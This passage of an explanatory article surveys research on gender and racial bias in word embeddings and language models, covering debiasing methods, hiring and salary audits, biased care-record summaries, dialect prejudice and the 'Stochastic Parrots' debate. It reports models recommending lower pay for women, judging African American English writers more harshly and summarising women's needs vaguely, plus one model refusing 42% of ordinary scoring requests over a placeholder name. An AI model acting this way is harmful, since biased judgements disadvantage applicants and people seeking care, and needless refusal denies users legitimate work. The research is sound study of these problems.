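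Someone has to decide which words should be neutral. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, such as "brother", and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words. They treated the rest as neutral and acknowledged that such choices are partly subjective. Equalising can also erase a useful distinction, because "grandfather" has a legal meaning, as in grandfathering a regulation, that "grandmother" lacks. A softer version of the method preserves more of the original embedding but removed less bias.

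The full correction reduced the share of stereotyped analogies by about two-thirds and hardly affected the standard tests of quality:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies judged stereotyped (%) | 19 | 6 |
| Word similarity, first test | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity, second test | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Solving analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 |

The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the corrected one completed it with "physician". After the correction, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end, although "bookkeeper" was. The researchers had no independent measure of indirect bias, so their evidence that they had reduced it was a few examples like the softball one.

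### Can an analogy reveal bias?

The paper's title and its main before-and-after result both depend on analogies. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that analogies are a poor test of bias. A standard solver cannot return any word from the question. If someone asks it "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it cannot answer "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. Nissim and colleagues changed the program so that it could:

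| Question | Usual answer | Answer when question words are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The most famous example of a sexist embedding is therefore partly a result of the search rule. The rule exists because most analogies need four different words. Without it, accuracy on a standard analogy test fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the solver repeated a word and answered, for example, that man is to king as woman is to king. So some of the impressive analogies, like some of the offensive ones, depend on the rule.

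Vector arithmetic still partly matches how people judge analogies. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate analogies completed by other people and by six language models. Completions that fitted the arithmetic more closely tended to get higher ratings.

Small changes in settings also change the answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate analogies gives "midwife" with their settings. These include a limit of the 50,000 most frequent words, which excludes "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. With a limit of 100,000 words, "gynecologist" becomes the answer. With the original word limit and a stricter distance limit, the answer is "doctors". It is also unclear whether "gynecologist" is a biased answer, because it could refer to a doctor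 for women rather than a woman who is a doctor.

People who look for biased analogies can also find them too easily. Nissim and colleagues describe another team that accidentally ran a query backwards and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The program had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police".

This criticism does not affect the ranking of occupations between "she" and "he", which needs no analogy solver. It partly affects the 150 generated pairs. The program's only input was "she" and "he", which left less room for a leading question, but it scored any pair of identical words zero, so it could never produce "doctor" for both. The fall from 19% to 6% is therefore weak evidence of how often the embedding treats an occupation the same for both sexes. Nissim and colleagues themselves insist that embeddings do encode human biases and that researchers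 need better tests for those biases.

### A test based on groups of words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when, say, female names share a key with family words and then with career words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity instead of reaction times. The association of a word *w* with two sets of words, *A* and *B*, is

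*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) − average cos(*w*, *b*),

where *a* runs over the words in *A* and *b* over those in *B*. If *A* is just "she" and *B* just "he", the association of "nurse" in the two-dimensional example is 0.96 before neutralising and 0 afterwards. The test then compares two groups of words, *X* and *Y*:

effect size = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over both groups.

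To see whether chance could explain a difference, the researchers compare it with the differences they get from dividing the same words into two equal groups in other ways.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They compared how strongly eight male and eight female names were associated with career words and family words. Male names were more associated with careers and female names with family, with an effect size of 1.81. Relative to male terms, female terms were also more associated with the arts than with mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24).

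The effect size cannot exceed 2, so 1.81 means that the male and female names separated almost completely, though not necessarily by much. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so a tiny difference in the same direction for every name would also score close to 2. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

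### Which articles create the association?

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced the link between men and science back to individual newspaper articles. Retraining an embedding without each article in turn would have taken too long, so they found a quick way to estimate how removing an article would shift the vectors. When they removed sets of articles and retrained the embedding, the actual changes closely matched the estimates.

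The researchers used 20 years of *New York Times* articles, most of which had almost no effect on the association. They removed the 10,000 articles they estimated contributed most to it, which were less than 1% of the total. The association's effect size in a word2vec embedding then fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogies.

Most of the 50 most influential articles were unsurprising. Those that strengthened the association were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers, and several were obituaries. One, "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", listed almost only men. Those that weakened it included interviews with female scientists and an article about unequal pay and recognition in astronomy.

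An article can therefore strengthen a stereotype without expressing one. The academy list may have been accurate, but it placed scientific words near male ones, and training uses only which words appear near each other. The associations depend as much on whom newspapers write about, and on who writes the text, as on the opinions in the articles.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in the association test. Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the result in a GloVe embedding. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can greatly shift a rare word's vector, so a large change in the score may come from only one or two words.

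### When does an accurate statistic become a biased judgement?

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender associations of 50 occupations with American employment figures for 2015. The more strongly an occupation was associated with female words, the higher its percentage of women tended to be, with a correlation of 0.90. They describe these associations as "veridical", meaning they match reality. The correlation is much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with ratings of stereotypes, but the two studies used different embeddings, occupations and measures of correlation.

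A stereotyped association can therefore be accurate as a statistic, and whether it is harmful depends on how a program uses it. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a historian who needs the association to infer from old job advertisements whether more men or women did a job. But a program that assesses job applicants should not use it, because the percentage of engineers who are women does not show whether a particular woman is a good engineer. Her qualifications and experience are much better evidence.

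Group statistics matter less when there is better evidence about the individual. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes a question about a man and a woman who have each recently performed surgery, and asks which is more likely to be a doctor. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 man in 100 and 1 woman in 200 are doctors, and that doctors are 100,000 times as likely as other people to have performed surgery. Before we learn about the surgery, the man is twice as likely to be a doctor. Afterwards, the probabilities are 99.9% for him and 99.8% for her. Anyone who still thought the woman much less likely to be a doctor would be giving the group statistic far too much weight.

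Likewise, the note records that Mrs Hale cannot bathe or climb stairs without help. That would be far better evidence of what she needs than her sex, even if women of 81 managed better at home on average than men of that age.

Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she", so a sentence sometimes gives no evidence of the person's gender. When Caliskan and colleagues gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences with this pronoun, it produced "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations in their study, it chose "he" in most cases and "she" in about a quarter, and the associations in the embedding predicted the choice almost perfectly.

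If 90% of nurses are women, "she" is the best single guess, but a translator that always uses "she" will describe every nurse as a woman. A guessed pronoun is also unfaithful to the Turkish, which doesn't specify gender. Giving both pronouns would avoid both problems.

The two teams disagree about what to do with accurate but stereotyped associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using the corrected embedding wherever possible, because programs could amplify the stereotypes. Caliskan and colleagues are sceptical, since removing the associations also removes information about the world, and prejudice can return through other words that stand in for gender. They prefer to control what a program does with the information. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan argues for deciding explicitly which biases are acceptable instead of trying to "sanitize or eliminate them".

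### What debiasing leaves behind

The worry about proxies was justified. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original Google News embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They had a program sort the words' corrected vectors into two clusters without using any gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

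They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 88.9% of them from the corrected vectors, compared with 98.3% from the original vectors. A second method tries to confine gender to one number in each vector during training, but the classifier was still right 96.5% of the time after they removed that number.

Neutralising removes only one direction out of 300, so most pairs of words remain about as similar as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. Neutralising reduced the correlation between this count and the occupation's original leaning only from 0.747 to 0.606.

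Some of the remaining clusters probably reflect subject matter. The most strongly male words included "teammate" and "training camp", and the most strongly female words included "bra" and "diets". Sports words would group together even in an embedding with no gender information. The 92.5% therefore doesn't measure how much prejudice remains, especially as the test used only the most strongly gendered words.

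The reason the words group together, however, makes little difference to a program that learns from examples. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that learns to screen CVs from a company's past decisions. If the company had favoured men, the program could learn to mark down applicants who mention softball, and then also mark down those who mention volleyball, because the two words have similar vectors. It could do this without seeing an applicant's name or sex, and even if each word were equally close to "he" and "she".

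## Do current models treat people differently by gender or race?

Word embeddings only store associations, but a chat model can score a job applicant or summarise a care record, so researchers can also test whether it treats people differently by gender or race. Like the comparison of Mr and Mrs Hale, the usual test gives the model two copies of a document that differ only in a name, a pronoun or the dialect. The method comes from studies of human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more interview callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

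When a model chooses between two candidates, the order in which they appear can look like bias. Suppose two models each compare a man and a woman with equally good CVs, 100 times with the woman listed first and 100 times with the man first. The figures are invented:

| | Woman chosen when listed first | Woman chosen when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 36 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 44 | 57 |

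Model A tends to pick whichever candidate is listed first, regardless of sex. Model B does too, but it also leans towards women. Both models would therefore seem to favour women if the woman were always listed first, and men if the man were. Testers need to average the results over both orders to see that only Model B favours women.

### Who gets the job?

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models by giving them a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models saw each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. Over 30,690 decisions in 70 professions, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Measured from an even 50% split, the effect of order was about twice the effect of gender.

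All 22 models significantly favoured women. Women were favoured in every profession, though not significantly for carpenters. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels, the shares were equal, as expected if the names had caused the difference.

The preference for women almost vanished when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. Language models had written all the CVs, and those for each profession were of similar quality. Forcing a choice between similar candidates can turn a very slight preference into a clear majority, so the 56.9% does not mean that a model would choose a woman over a much better qualified man. The preference matters most when an employer is choosing between similar finalists.

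Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, also found a preference for women when they tested models in Japanese. They converted 60 real résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under women's names. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, while Llama 3.3 70B had no significant one. The test included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in any of the hiring audits described here.

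Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made little difference to the gap overall. Removing the name nearly eliminated it, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the placeholder for the name triggered its safety filter.

### Higher scores but lower pay

A model may favour women in hiring but still recommend paying them less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women, and most models rated women as more qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women.

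The pay gap was generally small, at under three cents on the dollar across industries. The most extreme case, 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for a man, came from one model in one industry with one version of the prompt. The models are also old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, because the paper is based on a 2024 thesis.

Neither asking for reasons nor appealing to diversity and fairness reliably reduced the bias. However, Gerszberg and colleagues scored bias as 1 minus the p-value. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference scores close to 1, so the score is a poor measure of how much an instruction narrowed a gap.

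*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap in a much larger test. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female ones, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

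Names were not the only difference, though. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", and some descriptions, such as "technical lead", could reasonably affect pay. The researchers therefore took 300 of the résumés and combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. The table shows how much the male name details and the male-coded descriptions each raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate:

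| Model | Name, title and pronouns (%) | Descriptions (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | 1.03 | 0.62 |

The −0.41% for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance. In the other three models, a man's name alone raised the estimate, but the descriptions accounted for much of the gap. In the senior role, the name details had a significant effect only in Llama. A hiring service that removed names from applications would therefore fix only part of the problem if men and women describe the same work differently.

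### The wording of the advert

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the job advert instead of the résumé. They asked six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. In the gender test, half the adverts used assertive words such as "competitive", and half used cooperative words such as "supportive".

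Women scored slightly lower than men on average for the assertive adverts (6.72 against 6.85) and clearly higher for the cooperative ones (7.53 against 7.11). The two sets advertised different jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator, but the pattern was similar when the models saw the descriptions without the job titles.

For race, the researchers wrote two adverts for each job. One welcomed applicants from underrepresented groups, and the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities.

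| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the "cultural fit" wording penalises non-White candidates, whose scores fell further than White candidates' scores did. But White candidates still had the lowest average for both kinds of advert. Only Mistral clearly fitted the expected pattern, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones on the "cultural fit" adverts. The order reversed when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in these adverts, with White characters averaging 7.42 and Black characters 6.88.

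The candidates had no qualifications or work history, so the models had little besides gender or race to distinguish them. This probably made the differences larger than they would be with a full CV. Not every difference is clearly unfair, either. For example, a model may reasonably recommend a job more strongly to a Black job seeker if the advert explicitly welcomes applicants from underrepresented groups.

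### Why do the results point in different directions?

Much of the disagreement about gender disappears when the audits are sorted by task:

| Task | Whom the models favoured | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two similar CVs | Women | Rozado |
| Decide whether to hire one candidate | Women | Gerszberg and colleagues |
| Score one candidate's CV | Women, usually slightly | Rozado; Hoffstedde and colleagues; Gerszberg and colleagues |
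| Suggest a salary | Men, in most models | Gerszberg and colleagues; Keita and colleagues |
| Recommend a job to someone with no CV | Depended on the advert | Kitahara and Yamaguchi |

The preference for women also appeared in Japanese, so language does not seem to explain it. But Claude produced the Japanese résumés by converting existing ones, so this is weaker evidence about applications that Japanese job seekers write themselves.

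Post-training is a plausible cause. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question seems to invite discrimination, and Hoffstedde and colleagues mention a similar theory about preference training. This could also explain the pay gap if developers train models to avoid bias in hiring decisions but focus less on salary figures. Rozado leaves the cause open, and none of these audits tested the theory by comparing a model before and after post-training. Other researchers have made that comparison for calibration.

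Stereotypes from the training text may also contribute. Rozado found that the models chose women more often in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. The models could therefore have both a general lean towards women and stereotypes about particular jobs.

The results on race are harder to reconcile. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, another in which a GPT model gave Black men lower scores, and a third in which models favoured Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points. In their own test, Asian versions of the résumés had the highest average salary estimates, and White and Native American versions had the lowest. When both models played the ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5's estimates showed many significant racial differences and Llama's showed none. The models recognised only 8% of the White versions as White,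 so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled a minority background.

### Two summaries of one care record

Bias can be harder to see in a summary than in the scores or choices that hiring audits compare. In the care-record study described earlier, Rickman used notes of 200 to 500 words that social workers had written between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and rewrote each note as if the person described were of the other sex. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length. Each of the four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries.

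The first comparison used programs that rate how positive a text is. Rickman tested three of them on the original notes and rejected one because it rated the male and female versions differently, although they described identical circumstances. That program's bias could have been mistaken for bias in the summaries. Both remaining programs rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women than about men.

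In a care record, a more positive summary can be a disadvantage, because services go to the people who need them most. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, but "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, often to introduce how well a woman was managing. These pairs come from identical notes:

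| Man's summary | Woman's summary |
|---|---|
| "unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |
| A "serious fall" and a broken bone in his neck | Her "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| A "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility | Independent "despite her limitations" |

Summaries about women also began more often with phrases such as "The text describes", which take up space without giving information about the person. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men.

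Vague wording such as "her healthcare needs" can still be faithful to the record, so an entailment test would probably accept it. To find this kind of distortion, a care service would have to generate a second summary with the person's sex changed, which it would not otherwise need.

The two older models also included different facts for men and women. BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions" about her care, but left this out of the man's. In one of T5's pairs, the man's summary had "He is fine" where the woman's had "She was dishevelled".

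Llama 3 showed no significant differences. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a later commentary, cites this as a sign that training choices caused Gemma's bias. That is plausible, but the study did not compare how the two models were trained. Llama 3 had also prepared all the notes, which might have helped it summarise them consistently. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

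*Sex and gender in digital mental health* also states that Gemma turned women's physical problems into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". Rickman's results do not support this. Gemma used more mental-health words for men, and the model that used "emotional" more often for women was BART.

### Descriptions and decisions

Researchers distinguish between describing a group unfairly (representational harm) and giving it less of something, such as care, jobs or pay (allocational harm). Rickman's study is direct evidence of unequal description. Rickman argues that the summaries could lead to unequal care, but no care managers used them to make decisions, so the size of that effect is unknown. The hiring audits come closer to measuring allocation, but they record a model's recommendations, not employers' decisions.

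A model can describe people in similar terms but still make different decisions about them. In the experiment with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues also had the models write a short recommendation for each candidate. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a detectable effect on how warm or assertive the recommendation made the candidate sound, but it did change some of the salary estimates. An employer who checked only the recommendations for biased language could therefore miss differences in the salary estimates.

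### Why direct questions can miss bias

A model can reject an openly prejudiced statement and still follow the stereotype in a task that tests for it less obviously. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When a question did not contain enough information to identify the person it was about, GPT-4 correctly answered that the information was insufficient 98% of the time. It also disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when asked which of a married couple, Julia and Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management, GPT-4 tended to assign weddings to Julia and management to Ben.

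They also adapted the Implicit Association Test for chat models. Unlike the version for word embeddings, it needs no access to a model's vectors. The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels next to each. For "girl" and "boy", the score is

bias = share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype + share of "boy" words that fit the stereotype − 1.

In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to a girl and seven to a boy. Five of the girl's were arts or humanities and five of the boy's were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even division would score 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one would score 1.

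Eight models showed stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics, including race, gender, religion and health. The strongest results were for race. In one response, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". But these words also name colours, and "black" has negative meanings in English unrelated to people. The bias was smaller for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic names.

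The test also forces the model to assign every word. Stereotyped associations did go with stereotyped decisions in GPT-4, but the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second. Direct yes-or-no questions showed less bias. When asked whether female students should study science, GPT-4 said yes 91% of the time. As with Rozado's CVs, differences appeared mostly when the model compared two people rather than judging one.

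Some newer models show similar biases. Bai and colleagues found them in GPT-4o. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38, with the highest scores for race. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and GPT-4o 0.45, while a very small Qwen3 model scored 0.22, so a more capable model is not necessarily less biased on this test.

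Dialect can reveal a model's racial associations even when the text doesn't mention race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models Twitter posts in African American English and in standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, "intelligent" or "lazy".

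The 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a post by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, but dialect should not have affected the models' decisions.

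The answers were much more favourable when Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, descriptions of African Americans improved from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback. Descriptions of people who wrote in the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism and train models against it, but that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

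## What did the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argue, and how has it held up?

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that models would absorb prejudices from the web, like those about dialect that Hofmann and colleagues later found. BERT, from two years earlier, had 340 million adjustable numbers, while Google's new Switch-C had nearly 1.6 trillion. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether this growth was worth its costs. It is a survey and position paper with no new experiments, so its case depends on other people's evidence. It makes four main claims about language models:

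- A huge collection of web text still over-represents some people's views.
- A fixed collection preserves older social attitudes.
- Models learn the form of language without its meaning, and readers supply the coherence.
- Nobody is accountable for whether generated text is true.

The paper also argued that training ever larger models uses a lot of energy, and that the resulting climate damage falls mostly on the people who benefit least from the models.

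Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. According to Bender, Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and fired her in December 2020 after she challenged the demand. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research, and that the company had accepted Gebru's resignation after she set conditions for staying.

### Whose words does a web corpus contain?

Even a collection of billions of web pages can leave out many people's views, because many people write little or nothing online. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a review of the paper, Sánchez García and Gasser report that about 20% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet, compared with 78% in North America. More than half of web pages were in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people.

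People who are online don't contribute equally either. In surveys, only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. Moderation can also silence people. Bender and colleagues cite research that found cases on Twitter where people who received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs.

Developers then choose which pages to collect. For GPT-2, OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled the GPT-2 collection. Few sites link to the blogs where some older people discuss age discrimination, so this kind of selection easily misses them. The Reddit figures describe the people who chose the links rather than the people who wrote the pages, so they are only indirect evidence of whose writing was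 collected.

Word filters remove still more. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus left out every page that contained any of about 400 blocked words. Most of these words relate to sex, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list keeps out pornography, but it also contains "twink", a slang word used by gay men, so it removes pages that gay people wrote for one another.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues tested this filter using a program that guesses a text's dialect. They found that the filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. The claim that a large dataset is not necessarily representative has held up well.

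The effect of a skewed corpus on a finished assistant is harder to predict. Bender and colleagues expected models to reproduce and even amplify the biases in their training text. Yet all 22 models in Rozado's hiring test favoured women, which is not what one would expect from a shortage of women's writing. Post-training is a plausible reason, but its effects are uneven, as the results on dialect show. The paper's prediction therefore fits a model fresh from pretraining better than an assistant that has had a lot of further training.

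Bender and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious when a test finds no bias. Auditors have to decide in advance which groups to test for, and they usually start with the categories in American discrimination law. A model could pass those tests and still be biased against people because of their caste or accent.

### Does old text preserve old views?

Social movements change how people write about events. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also wrote about earlier cases. A model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia would have missed these changes. Bender and colleagues called this risk "value-lock" and doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

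That doubt hasn't held up. The leading companies now release new models several times a year, and their assistants can search the web. But developers usually add new text to the old text instead of replacing it. If a corpus has 90 pages that use an outdated term and 10 that use its replacement, adding 30 pages with the newer term still leaves the outdated one on 90 of 130 pages, or 69%. Search doesn't always help either. In the EBU's tests, Copilot answered a question about bird flu from a 2006 article.

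The paper suggested that further training on carefully chosen text might keep a model up to date, and by 2022 Bender could cite an experiment as partial proof that this works. Post-training now does something similar on a very large scale. It makes a model's attitudes easier to update, but someone at the company has to choose them. Bender and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. Men and women differ on what counts as sexual harassment online, so any rule a developer writes about it will match some people's views and not others'.

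### Form without meaning

The paper's best-known argument comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so a model trained to predict that text can learn how words combine but not what they mean.

Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate one of them well enough to make small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no useful reply. TIME quotes Bender's worry about the "danger inherent in people thinking it understands".

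If a model has no meaning to convey, any meaning in its output must come from the reader. People make sense of language by working out what its author believed and intended, and they do so even when there is no author. As an example of text that seems coherent, the paper includes a biography GPT-3 wrote of Dmitry Utkin, a leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It reads as though somebody had researched him, but it includes a seat in the Russian parliament that he never held. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random), which stitches word sequences together "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning".

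By 2021, researchers had good evidence that high test scores could be misleading. Niven and Kao had found in 2019 that BERT scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, only three points below untrained people. BERT was relying on clues such as the presence of the word "not". When Niven and Kao rewrote the test so that these clues no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

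### Do models represent anything beyond words?

Some of the dispute is about what "meaning" is. Bender and Koller define it as the link between an expression and what somebody intends to communicate by it. On this definition, a system with no intentions has no meaning to express, however well it performs.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed other definitions. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model could learn these relations from text. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), start from a common view in philosophy that a person who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by using the name as others do. They argue that a model's words might refer in the same way.

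The octopus is also a poor match for a model trained on the web. The octopus has seen only two people's messages, while web text discusses bears, sticks and ways to scare off animals at length. Today's assistants can give sensible advice about a bear attack, whether or not that counts as understanding.

A more direct test is to look inside a network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still work out from its activations which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position. The network had therefore learned a model of the board and used it to predict moves.

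The Othello result shows that training on sequences of symbols can produce more than a record of which symbols go together. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the moves determine its state completely, so the result doesn't show that a chat model has an accurate picture of the world.

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who went through the "parrot" passage sentence by sentence, points out that it describes what the *text* is grounded in, not what the model contains. The distinction matters because a model can represent something and still produce text that doesn't reflect it. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, for example, a network's activations held information about whether it would answer correctly, but the confidence it stated was almost unrelated to that information. "Stochastic Parrots" goes too far in saying that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the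 world", but researchers still have to check in each case whether the text reflects what the model represents.

### Does post-training change the argument?

Bender and colleagues argue that a model cannot have learned to communicate because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes the easy reply that much of the web is people doing just that, but he still thinks the data capture only the surface of these exchanges and not the intentions behind them. He is more doubtful of the claim that generated text involves no model of the reader, because companies use human feedback to fit the text to an imagined reader.

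Human feedback also weakens the premise that models learn only from form. Bender and Koller themselves accepted that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data in which people had labelled how texts relate to each other. Preference judgements and rewards for correct answers similarly give a model information that the text alone does not contain.

Bender has not changed her view. In her encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than a 1960s chatbot but "are also only manipulating linguistic form". She doesn't think giving them reliable documents solves the problem. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes her saying that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". This understates the value of documents, which supply facts that a model lacks, but the EBU's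 results show that assistants can still misreport the pages they cite.

Margaret Mitchell, whom the paper lists as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", has made a narrower claim. In a 2026 blog post she distinguishes language models from the AI systems that developers build around them, and says that the systems are not stochastic parrots. She also says that the phrase helps to stop people from humanising AI. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that humanising AI is a problem but disputes that the phrase was originally meant to make that argument. The post seems right to conclude that the critique fails on some readings and holds on others, and that the debate has dragged on because nobody defined the critique clearly.

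Another common reply is that people are parrots too. In 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender regards this as a way to deflect the criticism. The argument is also weak, because even if people predict words, they also see and handle the things they talk about, and they want things from their listeners.

### What do the proofs of 2026 show?

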